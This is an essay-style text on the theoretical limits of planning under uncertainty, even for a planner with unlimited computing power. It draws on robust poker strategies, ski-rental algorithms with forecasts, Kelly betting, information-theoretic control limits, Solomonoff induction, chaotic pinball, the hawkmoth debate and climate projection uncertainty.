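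A robust strategy can still be very profitable. On a public website, Cepheus won 87 per hand from the strongest fifth of the players who had played at least 500 hands. A professional typically hopes to win 50 per hand from a weaker opponent. But a large win isn't evidence of small regret, since the same players might have lost much more to someone who knew their habits.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) showed in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, using earlier programs, that specializing in one opponent is risky. They typically recorded 5 million hands played by a program, built a model of its habits, and calculated the best reply to the model. The reply to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 per hand against it. Against seven other programs, the same strategy lost every match by between 305 and 701 per hand, compared with the 750 a player loses by folding every hand.

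Their remedy, the restricted Nash response, lies between the two extremes. It is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game:

1. Before each hand, a hidden random draw decides what kind of opponent the player will face.
2. With probability p, the opponent has to follow the model.
3. With probability 1 − p, the opponent is free to play whatever hurts the player most.
4. The player doesn't see the result of the draw, so one strategy has to deal with both.

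At p = 0 this gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it gives the best reply to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any value in between, no strategy with equal or lower exploitability can win more against the model than the resulting strategy. If one could, the player could switch to it in the modified game, winning more against the model and losing no more against the free opponent, so the original strategy would not have been an equilibrium strategy.

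For the matches below, they chose p so that the exploitability was about 100 in the simplified game they used for the calculations. Each strategy took less than a day to compute on one processor.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium strategy | Restricted Nash response | Best reply to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 |

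The restricted response to A60 lost at most 45 to any of the other programs. This safety meant giving up 73% of the possible winnings against A60, but only 5% against S1399. Johanson and colleagues found that, in general, giving up a small amount of winnings could greatly reduce the risk.

The probability p plays much the same role here as the uncertainty budget in the knapsack problem. A computer can find the best strategy for each value of p, but choosing p means judging how far to trust the model. A poker player can base that judgment on millions of observed hands. A government preparing for a crisis with a new adversary may have only a few past crises to learn from, and the adversary may behave differently next time.

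### Stratego and newer games

Hold'em has only 1,326 possible private hands, while Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Methods that worked for poker needed too much computation at this scale, and an industrial project that spent millions of dollars on computing still didn't produce a program better than the best human players.

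Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) then trained the Stratego program Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars, as described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player ever, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play and had three weeks to look for a weakness. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

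The program first learns by playing against itself. During a match, it generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, simulates how each candidate move would play out under these arrangements, and shifts its choice towards the moves that did best. This comes close to testing a strategy on a scenario ensemble. However, the program learned from its own games which arrangements are likely, so its estimates could be poor for an opponent who sets up the pieces unusually. Niemeijer evidently didn't find a way to exploit this in 20 games.

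A similar result followed in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

These results support an important part of the argument from search, because better algorithms can now find strong robust strategies with little computation, even when the hidden information is enormous. But match results are poor evidence of how far a strategy is from unbeatable. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than earlier programs did, yet it was the most exploitable program in the comparison. The Generals.io program lost 26% of its games against one expert and 36% against the other. Some of those losses may be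 unavoidable when so much of the map is hidden, while others may come from mistakes that more training would remove, and the scores don't show how many are of each kind.

Sokota and colleagues think their approach could now help with many strategic problems, if people can build fast and accurate simulators of them. A Stratego simulator is accurate because the rules fully determine what each piece can do. In a trade negotiation, the programmer would have to guess what the other side wants and which offers it might invent, and more practice rounds would not correct a wrong guess.

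## Which limits hold for a planner with unlimited computing power?

In the knapsack and poker examples, search error was close to zero because people had found efficient algorithms for those particular problems. Some theorems limit what any planner can achieve, even one with no search error. Their proofs don't depend on running time, unlike the results on how hard planning problems are to compute, so the limits would hold even for a superintelligence with an infinitely fast computer. But each theorem rests on assumptions, and none covers every kind of planning.

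### When to buy skis

Computer scientists often study decisions under uncertainty with the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. A skier who knew the season's length would buy on the first day if it lasted at least b days and rent otherwise, paying b or the number of days, whichever is smaller.

Without foresight, a deterministic rule amounts to choosing a day t on which to buy skis if the season is still going. If the season then ends on day t, just after the purchase, the skier has paid t − 1 in rent and b for the skis.

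- If t is at most b, foresight would have cost t. The skier has paid (t − 1 + b)/t = 1 + (b − 1)/t times as much, which is at least 2 − 1/b.
- If t is more than b, foresight would have cost b. The ratio is (t − 1 + b)/b, which is more than 2 − 1/b.

A skier who never buys can do even worse, because the total rent has no limit. So no such rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 − 1/b, and buying on day b achieves that ratio. If skis cost 10, the skier rents for nine days, buys on the tenth and pays at most 19, while a skier who knew the season would last that long would have paid 10. The proof covers every possible buying day t, so the limit holds however much computing goes into choosing t.

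The skier can do better by choosing the day to buy at random, as long as the length of the season doesn't depend on the choice. If skis cost 10 times the daily rental, the best probabilities rise steadily from about 6% for the first day to about 15% for the tenth. The average cost is then 1.54 times the cost with foresight, however long the season lasts. For more expensive skis, the ratio rises towards e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) credits this result to Karlin and colleagues.

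To see why no lottery can beat 1.54, suppose the season has a 10% chance of ending after each day. On any morning, the skier can expect 10 more days of skiing, including that one, so renting to the end costs as much on average as buying. Every rule therefore costs 10 on average. A skier who knew the season's length in advance would pay 6.51 on average, and 10/6.51 is 1.54.

### The price of trusting a forecast

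A forecast of the season's length might help. A skier who trusts it completely buys on the first day if it predicts at least 10 days, and otherwise never buys. When the forecast is right, the skier pays no more than someone with perfect foresight. But if the forecast predicts 5 days and the season lasts 300, the skier pays 300 instead of 10.

In 2018, Kumar and colleagues published a rule with a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. The skier buys on day λb if the forecast is at least b days and on day b/λ if it is shorter, rounding up in both cases. The cost is at most 1 + λ times the cost with foresight if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is arbitrarily wrong.

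Setting λ to 0.5 guarantees ratios of 1.5 and 3. If skis cost 10, the skier buys on day 5 when the forecast is for a long season and on day 20 when it is for a short one.

| Forecast | What happens | Cost of the rule | Cost with foresight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 days | The forecast is right | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| At least 10 days | The season ends on day 5 | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Fewer than 10 days | The forecast is right | The rent | The same | 1 |
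| Fewer than 10 days | The season lasts 20 days or more | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

A skier who ignores the forecast and buys skis on day 10 never pays more than 1.9 times what she would have paid if she had known how long she would ski. Trusting the forecast halfway saves her money when it correctly predicts a long season, but weakens that guarantee.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, that a trade-off curve establishes a limit only if someone has also proved that no rule can beat it. Wei and Zhang (2020) give such a proof for ski rental in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*. Suppose skis cost 1 a day to rent and 10 to buy, the forecast is for a very long season, and the skier insists on a ratio of at most 1.5 if the forecast is right. The skier can then spend at most 15, which means buying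 by day 6. If the skier buys on day 6 and the season ends that day, the skier has paid 15 where foresight would have cost 6, a ratio of 2.5. Buying earlier makes the worst-case ratio higher. As skis get more expensive, this lower bound rises from 2.5 toward 3, the ratio that Kumar and colleagues' rule guarantees.

Wei and Zhang also proved a limit for lotteries. A skier who accepts a ratio of up to γ when the forecast is wrong can't guarantee a ratio below γ × ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)) when it is right. The table shows the best possible combinations for expensive skis.

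| Highest ratio if the forecast is wrong | Best guarantee if it is right, without a lottery | Best guarantee if it is right, with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | Impossible | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.05 |

A planner with unlimited computing power could find every point in this table but could not improve on any of them. To choose one, the planner would still have to judge how far to trust the forecast, as the poker player had to judge how far to trust the model of an opponent.

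These limits are for the least favourable forecast. With some forecasts, the skier can be protected against error without paying more when the forecast is right. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) shows that if the forecast is for fewer than b days, the skier can plan to buy on day b. This costs the minimum possible if the forecast is right and at most 2 − 1/b times the minimum if it is wrong.

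However, a rule on the best possible curve can be very sensitive to small forecast errors. Suppose skis cost 10, the forecast is 10 days, and the skier plans to buy on day 11. The skier pays 10 if the forecast is right but 20 if the season lasts one day longer. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) calls such rules brittle and finds that, in some problems, a planner can avoid brittleness only by accepting a worse guarantee.

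The conflict remains when a forecast gives probabilities instead of a single number. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) measures a skier's loss relative to a skier who knows the true probabilities. A strategy that limits this loss to about √b when the forecast is right can lose at least on the order of b log b when the forecast is wrong.

How much a planner sacrifices varies greatly by problem. Wei and Zhang also study scheduling jobs of unknown length on a computer to keep the sum of their finishing times low. With 100 jobs, sharing time equally among the unfinished ones keeps that sum within 1.98 times the optimum. Under a rule that is optimal whenever its forecast is right, the sum may reach 100 times the optimum when the forecast is wrong. For a buyer of electricity, *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) proves lower bounds that depend on κ, roughly the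 ratio of the highest possible price to the lowest. If κ is 10,000, the worst-case ratio to the optimum is at least 29 without forecasts, and at least about 830 for a buyer who requires nearly optimal results when the forecast is right.

The conflict almost disappears in some other problems, such as paging, where a computer with a small, fast memory has to choose which page of data to remove when it needs space for another. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (2026) presents an algorithm that matches perfect foresight when forecasts are right and stays within a constant of the best possible guarantee when they are wrong. One likely reason is that the computer can reload a wrongly removed page with little extra work, whereas the skier can't return the skis. Without reliable forecasts, though, even the best possible guarantee for a memory of 1,000 pages allows about 7.5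 times as many page loads as perfect foresight would need.

### Betting on a biased coin

Ski rental shows how large the gap can be but not which part of it comes from what. Repeated betting, which John Kelly analysed in 1956, allows an exact answer. In each round, a coin lands heads with probability p. The bettor divides all available money between the two sides, putting a share q on heads, and the winning side pays back double. The money is therefore multiplied by 2q after heads and by 2(1 − q) after tails. The bettor wants it to grow as fast as possible in the long run, and the average growth per round, in bits, is

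p log₂(2q) + (1 − p) log₂(2(1 − q)) = 1 − H(p) − D(p‖q).

Growth of one bit means that the money doubles, as it would in every round for a bettor with perfect foresight. The two terms after the 1 make up the gap:

- H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next toss is when p is known.
- D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the divergence, the penalty for betting as though the probability were q. It is zero only if q equals p, so *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) gives betting the true probabilities as Kelly's optimal strategy.

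Suppose p is 0.7, but the bettor knows only that it lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The bet with the best worst case is q = 0.6. No other bet would do as well if p were 0.6, and this bet does better at any higher p than it would at 0.6. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) derives a general version of this result, in which the bettor uses the most uncertain of the possible distributions.

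| What the bettor knows | Share on heads | Growth per round (bits) | Typical multiple of the money after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every toss in advance | All or nothing | 1 | 10³⁰ |
| p = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.119 | 3,700 |
| p is between 0.6 and 0.9 (best worst case) | 0.6 | 0.088 | 430 |
| p is between 0.6 and 0.9 (minimax regret) | 0.76 | 0.105 | 1,400 |

The gap between the bet of 0.6 and perfect foresight is 0.912 bits a round. Missing information accounts for 0.881 of this and model error for 0.031. Sampling error and search error are both zero, because anyone can find the best bet with a pocket calculator. *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling* (Boyd, 2018) warns that finding the most cautious bet can be intractable when the set of possible probabilities is complicated. In such cases, a faster computer could help only with finding that bet.

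The bet in the last row of the table minimizes the largest regret, counting each possible value of p as a separate future. It does better than the cautious bet at p = 0.7. But if p were 0.6, it would shrink the bettor's money by about 4% a round, while the cautious bet would grow it by 2%. More computing power can't determine which of the two rules a bettor should prefer.

The same formula explains how a bettor with imperfect knowledge can make money. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) writes the growth rate as the bookmaker's divergence from the true probabilities minus the bettor's. Here even odds imply a probability of 0.5, so the bookmaker's error adds 0.119 bits to the growth rate and the bettor's error subtracts 0.031.

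### Computing does not add information

A planner with a vast computer might hope to get more out of the available data and so predict the tosses better. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, limits this. Let X be what the planner wants to know, Y the data, and Z anything the planner computes from Y, with or without the help of random numbers. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

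where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

For example, suppose a fair coin decides each round, and the bettor gets a tip that is right 80% of the time. The tip carries 1 − H(0.8) = 0.278 bits of information about the toss. The bettor gets a growth rate of exactly that amount by putting 80% of the money on the side the tip favours. Running a trillion simulations on the tip can't raise that rate. The same theorem applies to simulated futures, because a computer produces them from the planner's data, existing knowledge and random numbers.

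This is an upper limit, and real planners may fall far short of it. For example, an intercepted message in a strong cipher can contain almost all the information in the original text, because only one key gives a readable result. Finding that key might take longer than the age of the universe, but a planner with unlimited computing power would read the message at once. A faster computer can therefore get much more out of existing data, but once it has extracted everything, only new observations can help.

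### Observation and control

Planners also act on the world, and they could try to make it more predictable instead of forecasting it. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on this. They measure control by how much a controller reduces the entropy of a system, that is, how far it narrows down the states in which the system may end up. Their result is

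ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X; C),

where X is the system's initial state, C is the controller's choice of action, and the blind term is the largest reduction possible without observing the system. Each bit of information about the system therefore allows at most one extra bit of control. The proof rests on a simple idea. After an observation, the controller is in the position of a blind controller facing a system with less uncertainty. The observation has removed at most I(X; C) bits, and the action can remove no more than the best blind action could.

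Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller can flip it or leave it alone, and the goal is to turn it off. Without information about the switch's position, the controller achieves nothing, since flipping a random switch leaves it just as random. With one bit of information, it can always turn the switch off. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits, and the controller reduces the entropy by the same amount. The controller would need no information if it also had a button that turned the switch off whatever its position. Similarly, the levee that holds in every future works without a forecast.

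The theorem would also limit a superintelligence trying to control a chaotic system that it can't predict. If every available action lets small uncertainties double at each step, the controller needs at least one bit of new information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives an example using a chaotic equation. Small adjustments based on the system's current position held it near a chosen value from step 50 to step 150, and it became erratic again as soon as the adjustments stopped. This kind of control requires working sensors, however powerful the computer is.

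The theorem has two limitations for planning. Its blind term is a maximum over all the forms the initial uncertainty could take. A blind controller may do much worse than this in the actual case, and an observation may then be more useful than the formula suggests. The theorem is also stated in bits rather than losses. In the levee case with a 0.1 chance of a large rise, knowing which future will occur provides 0.47 bits and saves an average of 16. If all the costs were a thousand times higher, the same 0.47 bits would save 16,000. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions.

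### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s and 1970s, Ray Solomonoff worked out how an ideal predictor could learn without knowing in advance what kind of process produced its data. Given a sequence of symbols, the predictor assigns probabilities to the next one. It starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives each an initial weight of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. After each symbol, the predictor shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave that symbol a higher probability.

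No computer can run the ideal predictor exactly, even with unlimited time and memory, because no program can compute K in every case.

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* states a general form of Solomonoff's error bound. The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all steps, have an expected total of at most ln(1/w), where w is the initial weight of the true hypothesis. If a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe has weight 2^(−K), the bound is about 0.69K. For a true environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected total error is therefore at most about 693, even over infinitely many predictions.

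This bound is mainly good news, since it means the predictor eventually learns the true probabilities. But the predictor makes errors while it learns, and a more complex environment can increase them. Suppose a sequence starts with 1,000 binary digits chosen by tossing a fair coin and continues with zeros forever. Someone who knew the digits would make no mistakes, but anyone else would get half of the first 1,000 wrong, averaged over all the possible sequences. The best prediction for each of these digits is a probability of one half, which gives a total squared error of 500, not far below the bound. Hutter shows that no other predictor can have significantly smaller bounds in general.

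A related bound covers decisions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* scales the loss at each step from 0 to 1 and compares the total loss L of a planner who relies on the ideal predictor with the total loss L* of one who knows the true probabilities:

(√L − √L*)² ≤ 2 ln(1/w).

For an environment of 1,000 bits, if the informed planner loses 10,000 in total, the other planner loses at most about 18,800. If the informed planner loses a million over a longer period, the other loses at most 7.6% more. The loss from model error therefore becomes a small share of the total over a long series of decisions, but the loss from missing information remains, because L* includes it. The bound is much less useful to a city that builds one levee and has to rely on it for eighty years.

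The proofs assume that the true environment is one of the hypotheses, or close to one, and that the predictor's choices don't affect what comes next. They therefore don't cover a planner whose actions change the world or destroy the chance to learn from it.

Replacing the ideal predictor with a real program adds another limit. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. This holds even with unlimited computation and data, so no simple program can predict well in every environment.

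### Are these limits too pessimistic?

An obvious objection to worst-case analysis is that the length of a ski season isn't chosen to hurt the skier. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) acknowledges that worst-case analysis is often too pessimistic about an algorithm's performance and can rank algorithms in the wrong order.

Suppose skis cost 10 to buy and 1 a day to rent, and nine seasons in ten last 3 days while the rest last 30. A skier who knows these odds rents for three days and buys on the fourth, at an average cost of 4.0. A skier who knows each season's length in advance pays 3.7 on average. The cautious rule of buying on day 10 costs 4.6 on average, which is 1.24 times the cost with foresight, compared with a worst-case ratio of 1.9. So the objection is right that the gap is much smaller than the worst case in many ordinary cases.

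However, the better result depends on knowing the probabilities. If the short seasons last 4 days instead of 3, the skier who buys on the fourth day pays 13 every time, while the cautious rule costs 5.5 on average and foresight costs 4.6. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, warns that designing for an assumed distribution can lead to such overfitting. Under deep uncertainty, the planner has no reliable distribution to design for.

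A real program that approximates the ideal predictor can also do well on average but badly in rare cases. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) measures the approximation's shortfall as η. The extra squared error is at most 0.69η when averaged over environments using the predictor's initial weights, but it can be of the order of η × 2^K in the worst environments, where K is the number of bits needed to describe the environment. If η is 0.001 and K is 30, the average is below 0.0007 but the worst case is around a million. More computing can reduce η and therefore both figures. But the low average depends on the predictor's initial weights, which may give very little weight to the real world.

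The objection also doesn't apply to every limit. The coin bettor's loss of 0.881 bits is an average at a known probability, and the limits on data processing and control also concern averages. The ratio of 1.54 for ski rental also arises when no adversary sets the season's length and the skier knows the daily chance that the season will end. The whole difference then comes from missing information.

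## Can computation reduce uncertainty about the model itself?

The skier and the coin bettor know the rules of their problems, but planners for coasts, rivers and power grids also have to worry that their model of the world is wrong. The phrase "irreducible model uncertainty" covers several different problems, and more computing removes some of them completely. A superintelligence therefore need not lose as much to model uncertainty as other planners do.

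### Five problems with one name

Suppose a city's engineers can't say how likely the sea is to rise a lot. There are at least five possible reasons:

| Reason | Example | What more computing can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has worked out what a known model implies | The engineers trust their ice-sheet model but have run it only ten times | Remove the problem |
| Nobody has extracted all that the existing data show | Old tide records contain a pattern that everyone has missed | Often reduce the problem |
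| Several models fit the data equally well | In one model the ice melts steadily, and in another it collapses above a temperature that the world has not yet reached | Find a measurement that would separate the models |
| Nobody has collected the data | No one has surveyed the rock under the ice | Help choose what to survey |
| Nobody has put the possibility in a model | Every model lacks the same process | Suggest new models |

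Running a trusted model too few times causes sampling error, which a faster computer can largely remove by running the model more times. Learning more from old records takes good methods as well as computing power, and the data-processing inequality means that no method can extract more information than the records contain.

Uncertainty about which model is right is harder to reduce. Suppose two ice-sheet models fit every measurement so far, but one gives a 0.1 chance of a large rise and the other gives 0.4. A city that minimizes its largest regret builds the high levee for 100. If the first model is right, that is 20 more than the low levee would cost on average. Running the two models more times would not reduce that extra cost.

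The computer could instead search for a measurable quantity that the two models predict differently, such as the temperature of the water under a particular ice shelf. If the city thought the models equally likely, learning which was right would lower its average cost from 100 to 90, so a measurement that identified the right model would be worth up to 10. Someone would still have to take that measurement in the field.

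Planners may not know which of these problems they have. Two models may seem to fit the data equally well only because nobody has analysed the data properly.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Some data are impossible to collect. Heninger (2023), who co-wrote the AI Impacts essay on chaos, gives an example based on a simplified game of pinball. A ball rolls without friction on a flat board and bounces between three round disks, and the player tries to keep it there for as long as possible. The disks have a radius R of 2 cm and are L = 5 cm apart. A small error in the ball's path grows as follows:

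1. If the path is off by a distance d, the ball hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The angle of the surface differs by at least d/R.
2. The ball bounces off at an angle that differs by twice as much.
3. By the time the ball has travelled the distance L to the next disk, its path is off by at least 2dL/R, which is 5d.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, and 5¹² is about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Placing the ball more precisely would not help, because quantum mechanics would then make its speed less certain.

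Better instruments help only a little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and placing it a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine more. Heninger expects that a superintelligence might build better cameras and boards and so predict the ball better than people can after eight bounces, but it would soon reach the same limit.

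This hard limit comes from missing information about the ball's exact position, not from uncertainty about the model. The player knows the rules exactly, and following one path takes only simple geometry. A planner with a powerful computer could still work out how likely the ball is to go each way and choose the best plan for those probabilities.

The limit on prediction is also a poor measure of how well someone can play. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them.

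### An unlimited computer with a slightly wrong equation

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) address error in the model itself in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being that knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, and has enough computing power to work out the whole future. Frigg and colleagues give this demon two apprentices who can also compute without limit. The Senior Apprentice knows the true laws but can measure the present only approximately. The Freshman Apprentice also measures only approximately, and his equation is slightly wrong.

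The apprentices' test is to forecast the number of fish in a pond. Let r be that number as a share of the most the pond can hold. In the Freshman's equation, next week's r is 4r(1 − r). The true value is lower by 0.08u(1 − 4u), where u = r(1 − r). This difference is never more than 0.005.

Each apprentice starts with 1,024 values of r that are consistent with the measurement, applies an equation to all of them week after week, and counts how many end up in each of 32 equal ranges. After two and four weeks, the two forecasts overlap fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlap at all, so the Freshman considers what actually happens very unlikely. Frigg and colleagues repeated this from 2,048 starting points. At eight weeks, the Freshman's probabilities were close to the Senior's in only about a quarter of cases and seriously misleading in almost half.

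The small error has such a large effect because errors in this equation double each week on average. At that rate, an error of 0.005 in the first week grows to about 0.6 by the eighth, more than half the possible range.

Even the four-week forecast is less reliable than it looks. The Freshman opens a casino that takes bets on the number of fish four weeks ahead, at odds that would be fair if his probabilities were right. Nine gamblers, who know no more about the fish than the casino does, start with £1,000 each and follow simple rules, such as always betting a tenth of their money on outcomes to which the casino assigns a probability between 1/16 and 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times their starting money. Over 2,048 repetitions, most casinos that start with £1 million go bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasts longer than 40.

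More computing can't fix the Freshman's forecasts, since he already has an unlimited amount, but he never uses it to check his equation. Frigg and colleagues themselves cite an argument by Judd and Smith that a wrong model generally has no path that matches a long series of observations. The Freshman could therefore try every possible starting value, find that none reproduces the fish counts, and conclude that his equation is wrong.

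In this pond the Freshman could also find the correction. His equation overestimates the fish population by an average of about 0.0025. If each count were accurate to about 0.001, comparing his predictions with a year of weekly counts would reveal the error. So his problem is partly a failure to learn from data. A planner forecasting a climate that nobody has yet observed can't check the model this way.

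The Freshman could also admit that his equation might be off by 0.005 and run many slightly different equations, as in exploratory modeling. His forecast for the eighth week would then be vague, and he would have to offer much more cautious odds, but this would hurt him less than being confidently wrong.

### How typical is the pond?

Frigg and colleagues call the damage from a slightly wrong model the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting conditions grows. They use the idea of structural stability to argue that the hawkmoth effect is common. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if changing its equation a little changes its behaviour only a little. Mathematicians have proved that some systems lack this property and can't be closely approximated by any system that has it. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear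 model for prediction should first show that it is structurally stable. They acknowledge that they have only a plausibility argument, not a proof, that the forecasts of unstable models will drift apart as the Freshman's did.

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that most of these claims are overstated. One of their points is that a climate projection, unlike a forecast of the fish in a given week, concerns how long-run averages change under given emissions, and those averages don't depend on the exact starting conditions. The pond gives this reply some support, because the two apprentices' forecasts look similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, when both have spread out to the long-run pattern. But Frigg and colleagues warn that nobody can count on this in other systems, since a slightly different equation may have a different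 long-run pattern.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, dispute the mathematics. They argue that a lack of structural stability means only that, however small the changes allowed to a system's equations, at least one makes it behave qualitatively differently. Nearly all the other changes might leave the forecasts almost the same, and even the exception need not alter them by much. They point out that the solar system isn't structurally stable, yet astronomers predict the planets very well.

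Nabergall and colleagues also prove that adding a small enough amount of any function to the Freshman's equation keeps it within 0.005 of the original. Some of these altered equations diverge from the original quickly, while others stay close forever. The butterfly effect matters because small measurement errors are normal. However, they see no reason to think that the mistakes scientists normally make in their models resemble the one in the pond.

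Another of their objections is weaker. The error in the Freshman's equation is tiny only while r lies between 0 and 1, and at r = 3 it would be about 12. They take this as a sign that the equations were never close. But the number of fish can't be three times the most the pond can hold, so the large error doesn't affect the forecasts.

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith maintain that the criticisms fail. Nabergall and colleagues agree that even the best climate models are unsuitable for some projections that matter to policy, but they blame specific causes, such as poorly understood processes and coarse maps of the terrain.

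The pond example proves that unlimited computing power doesn't guarantee good probabilities. It doesn't show how often small model errors ruin a forecast, which probably varies a great deal between systems. Meanwhile, it seems sensible to follow Thompson and Smith's advice in *Escape from model land* and base decisions on the best estimate of what will happen in the real world rather than on the "optimal" result of an imperfect simulation. They argue that this makes decisions more robust.

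### Hurricanes and the limits of nature

If a forecast is as good as nature allows, a better method can't improve it. AI models have recently made hurricane forecasts markedly more accurate, even though the atmosphere is no less chaotic than before, so the earlier forecasts had not reached that limit.

AI weather models learn patterns from decades of past weather, so some of the error that people might have attributed to nature was a failure to learn from data. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error has the same cause. Further gains will probably come in small steps, as with the pinball.

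Forecasters can also learn unusually quickly from hurricanes, because several form every year and each forecast can be checked within days. A city planning for the sea level in eighty years has no such record of tested forecasts, and more computation cannot produce one any sooner.

### Where the uncertainty in climate forecasts comes from

Climate scientists have measured how much of their uncertainty comes from each source. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, used 15 climate models and three scenarios for future emissions. They divided the total variance of the temperature forecasts into three parts:

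1. They fitted a smooth curve to each model's temperatures, to represent its response to greenhouse gases. The variance between the curves of different models, under the same emissions, is model uncertainty.
2. The variance of the temperatures around each curve is natural variability, such as a run of warm or cool years.
3. The variance between the average results for different emissions is scenario uncertainty.

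For the next decade, natural variability made up 40% to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, differences between models were the largest source almost everywhere. By the ninth decade, uncertainty about emissions was larger over much of the globe, though not near the poles.

Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, repeated the exercise with two later generations of models, CMIP5 and CMIP6. The table gives each source's share of the uncertainty in local temperature forecasts, averaged over the globe.

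| Decade | Generation | Natural variability | Differences between models | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | Older (CMIP5) | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| 2015–2024 | Newer (CMIP6) | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | Older (CMIP5) | 9% | 26% | 65% |
| 2045–2054 | Newer (CMIP6) | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | Older (CMIP5) | 2% | 24% | 74% |
| 2085–2094 | Newer (CMIP6) | 1% | 45% | 54% |

More computing can do little about natural variability, because the climate is chaotic and knowing the atmosphere's starting state stops improving forecasts after a few years at most. Ocean measurements can improve forecasts for the next decade or so. Hawkins and Sutton estimated that cutting natural variability's contribution by a fifth would reduce the total uncertainty for that decade by about 8% to 12% in most regions.

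The differences between models can in principle be reduced, since they come from the models' imperfections. But Lehner and colleagues observe that progress is slow. Years of further development increased the differences, because some of the newer models warm much more in response to greenhouse gases. Part of the change in the table arises because the newer models use recorded emissions up to 2014 and the older ones only up to 2005.

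Existing data can reduce this disagreement. Lehner and colleagues gave each model a weight of

w = 1 / (x + |m − x|),

where x is the warming trend that scientists observed from 1981 to 2014 and m is the trend in the model. A model that warms twice as fast as the real world gets half the weight of one that matches it. This narrowed the range of forecasts for the first decades, especially among the newer models, and took almost no computing.

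Some of the apparent disagreement also came from running each model too few times. Hawkins and Sutton had fitted each curve to a single run, so the curve followed any natural swing that lasted for decades, and their method counted that swing as a difference between models. Lehner and colleagues tested how much this matters by treating many runs of one model as if they came from different models. The differences between models should have been zero, but for temperatures in the British Isles they made up as much as 10% to 50% of the total uncertainty, depending on which model they used.

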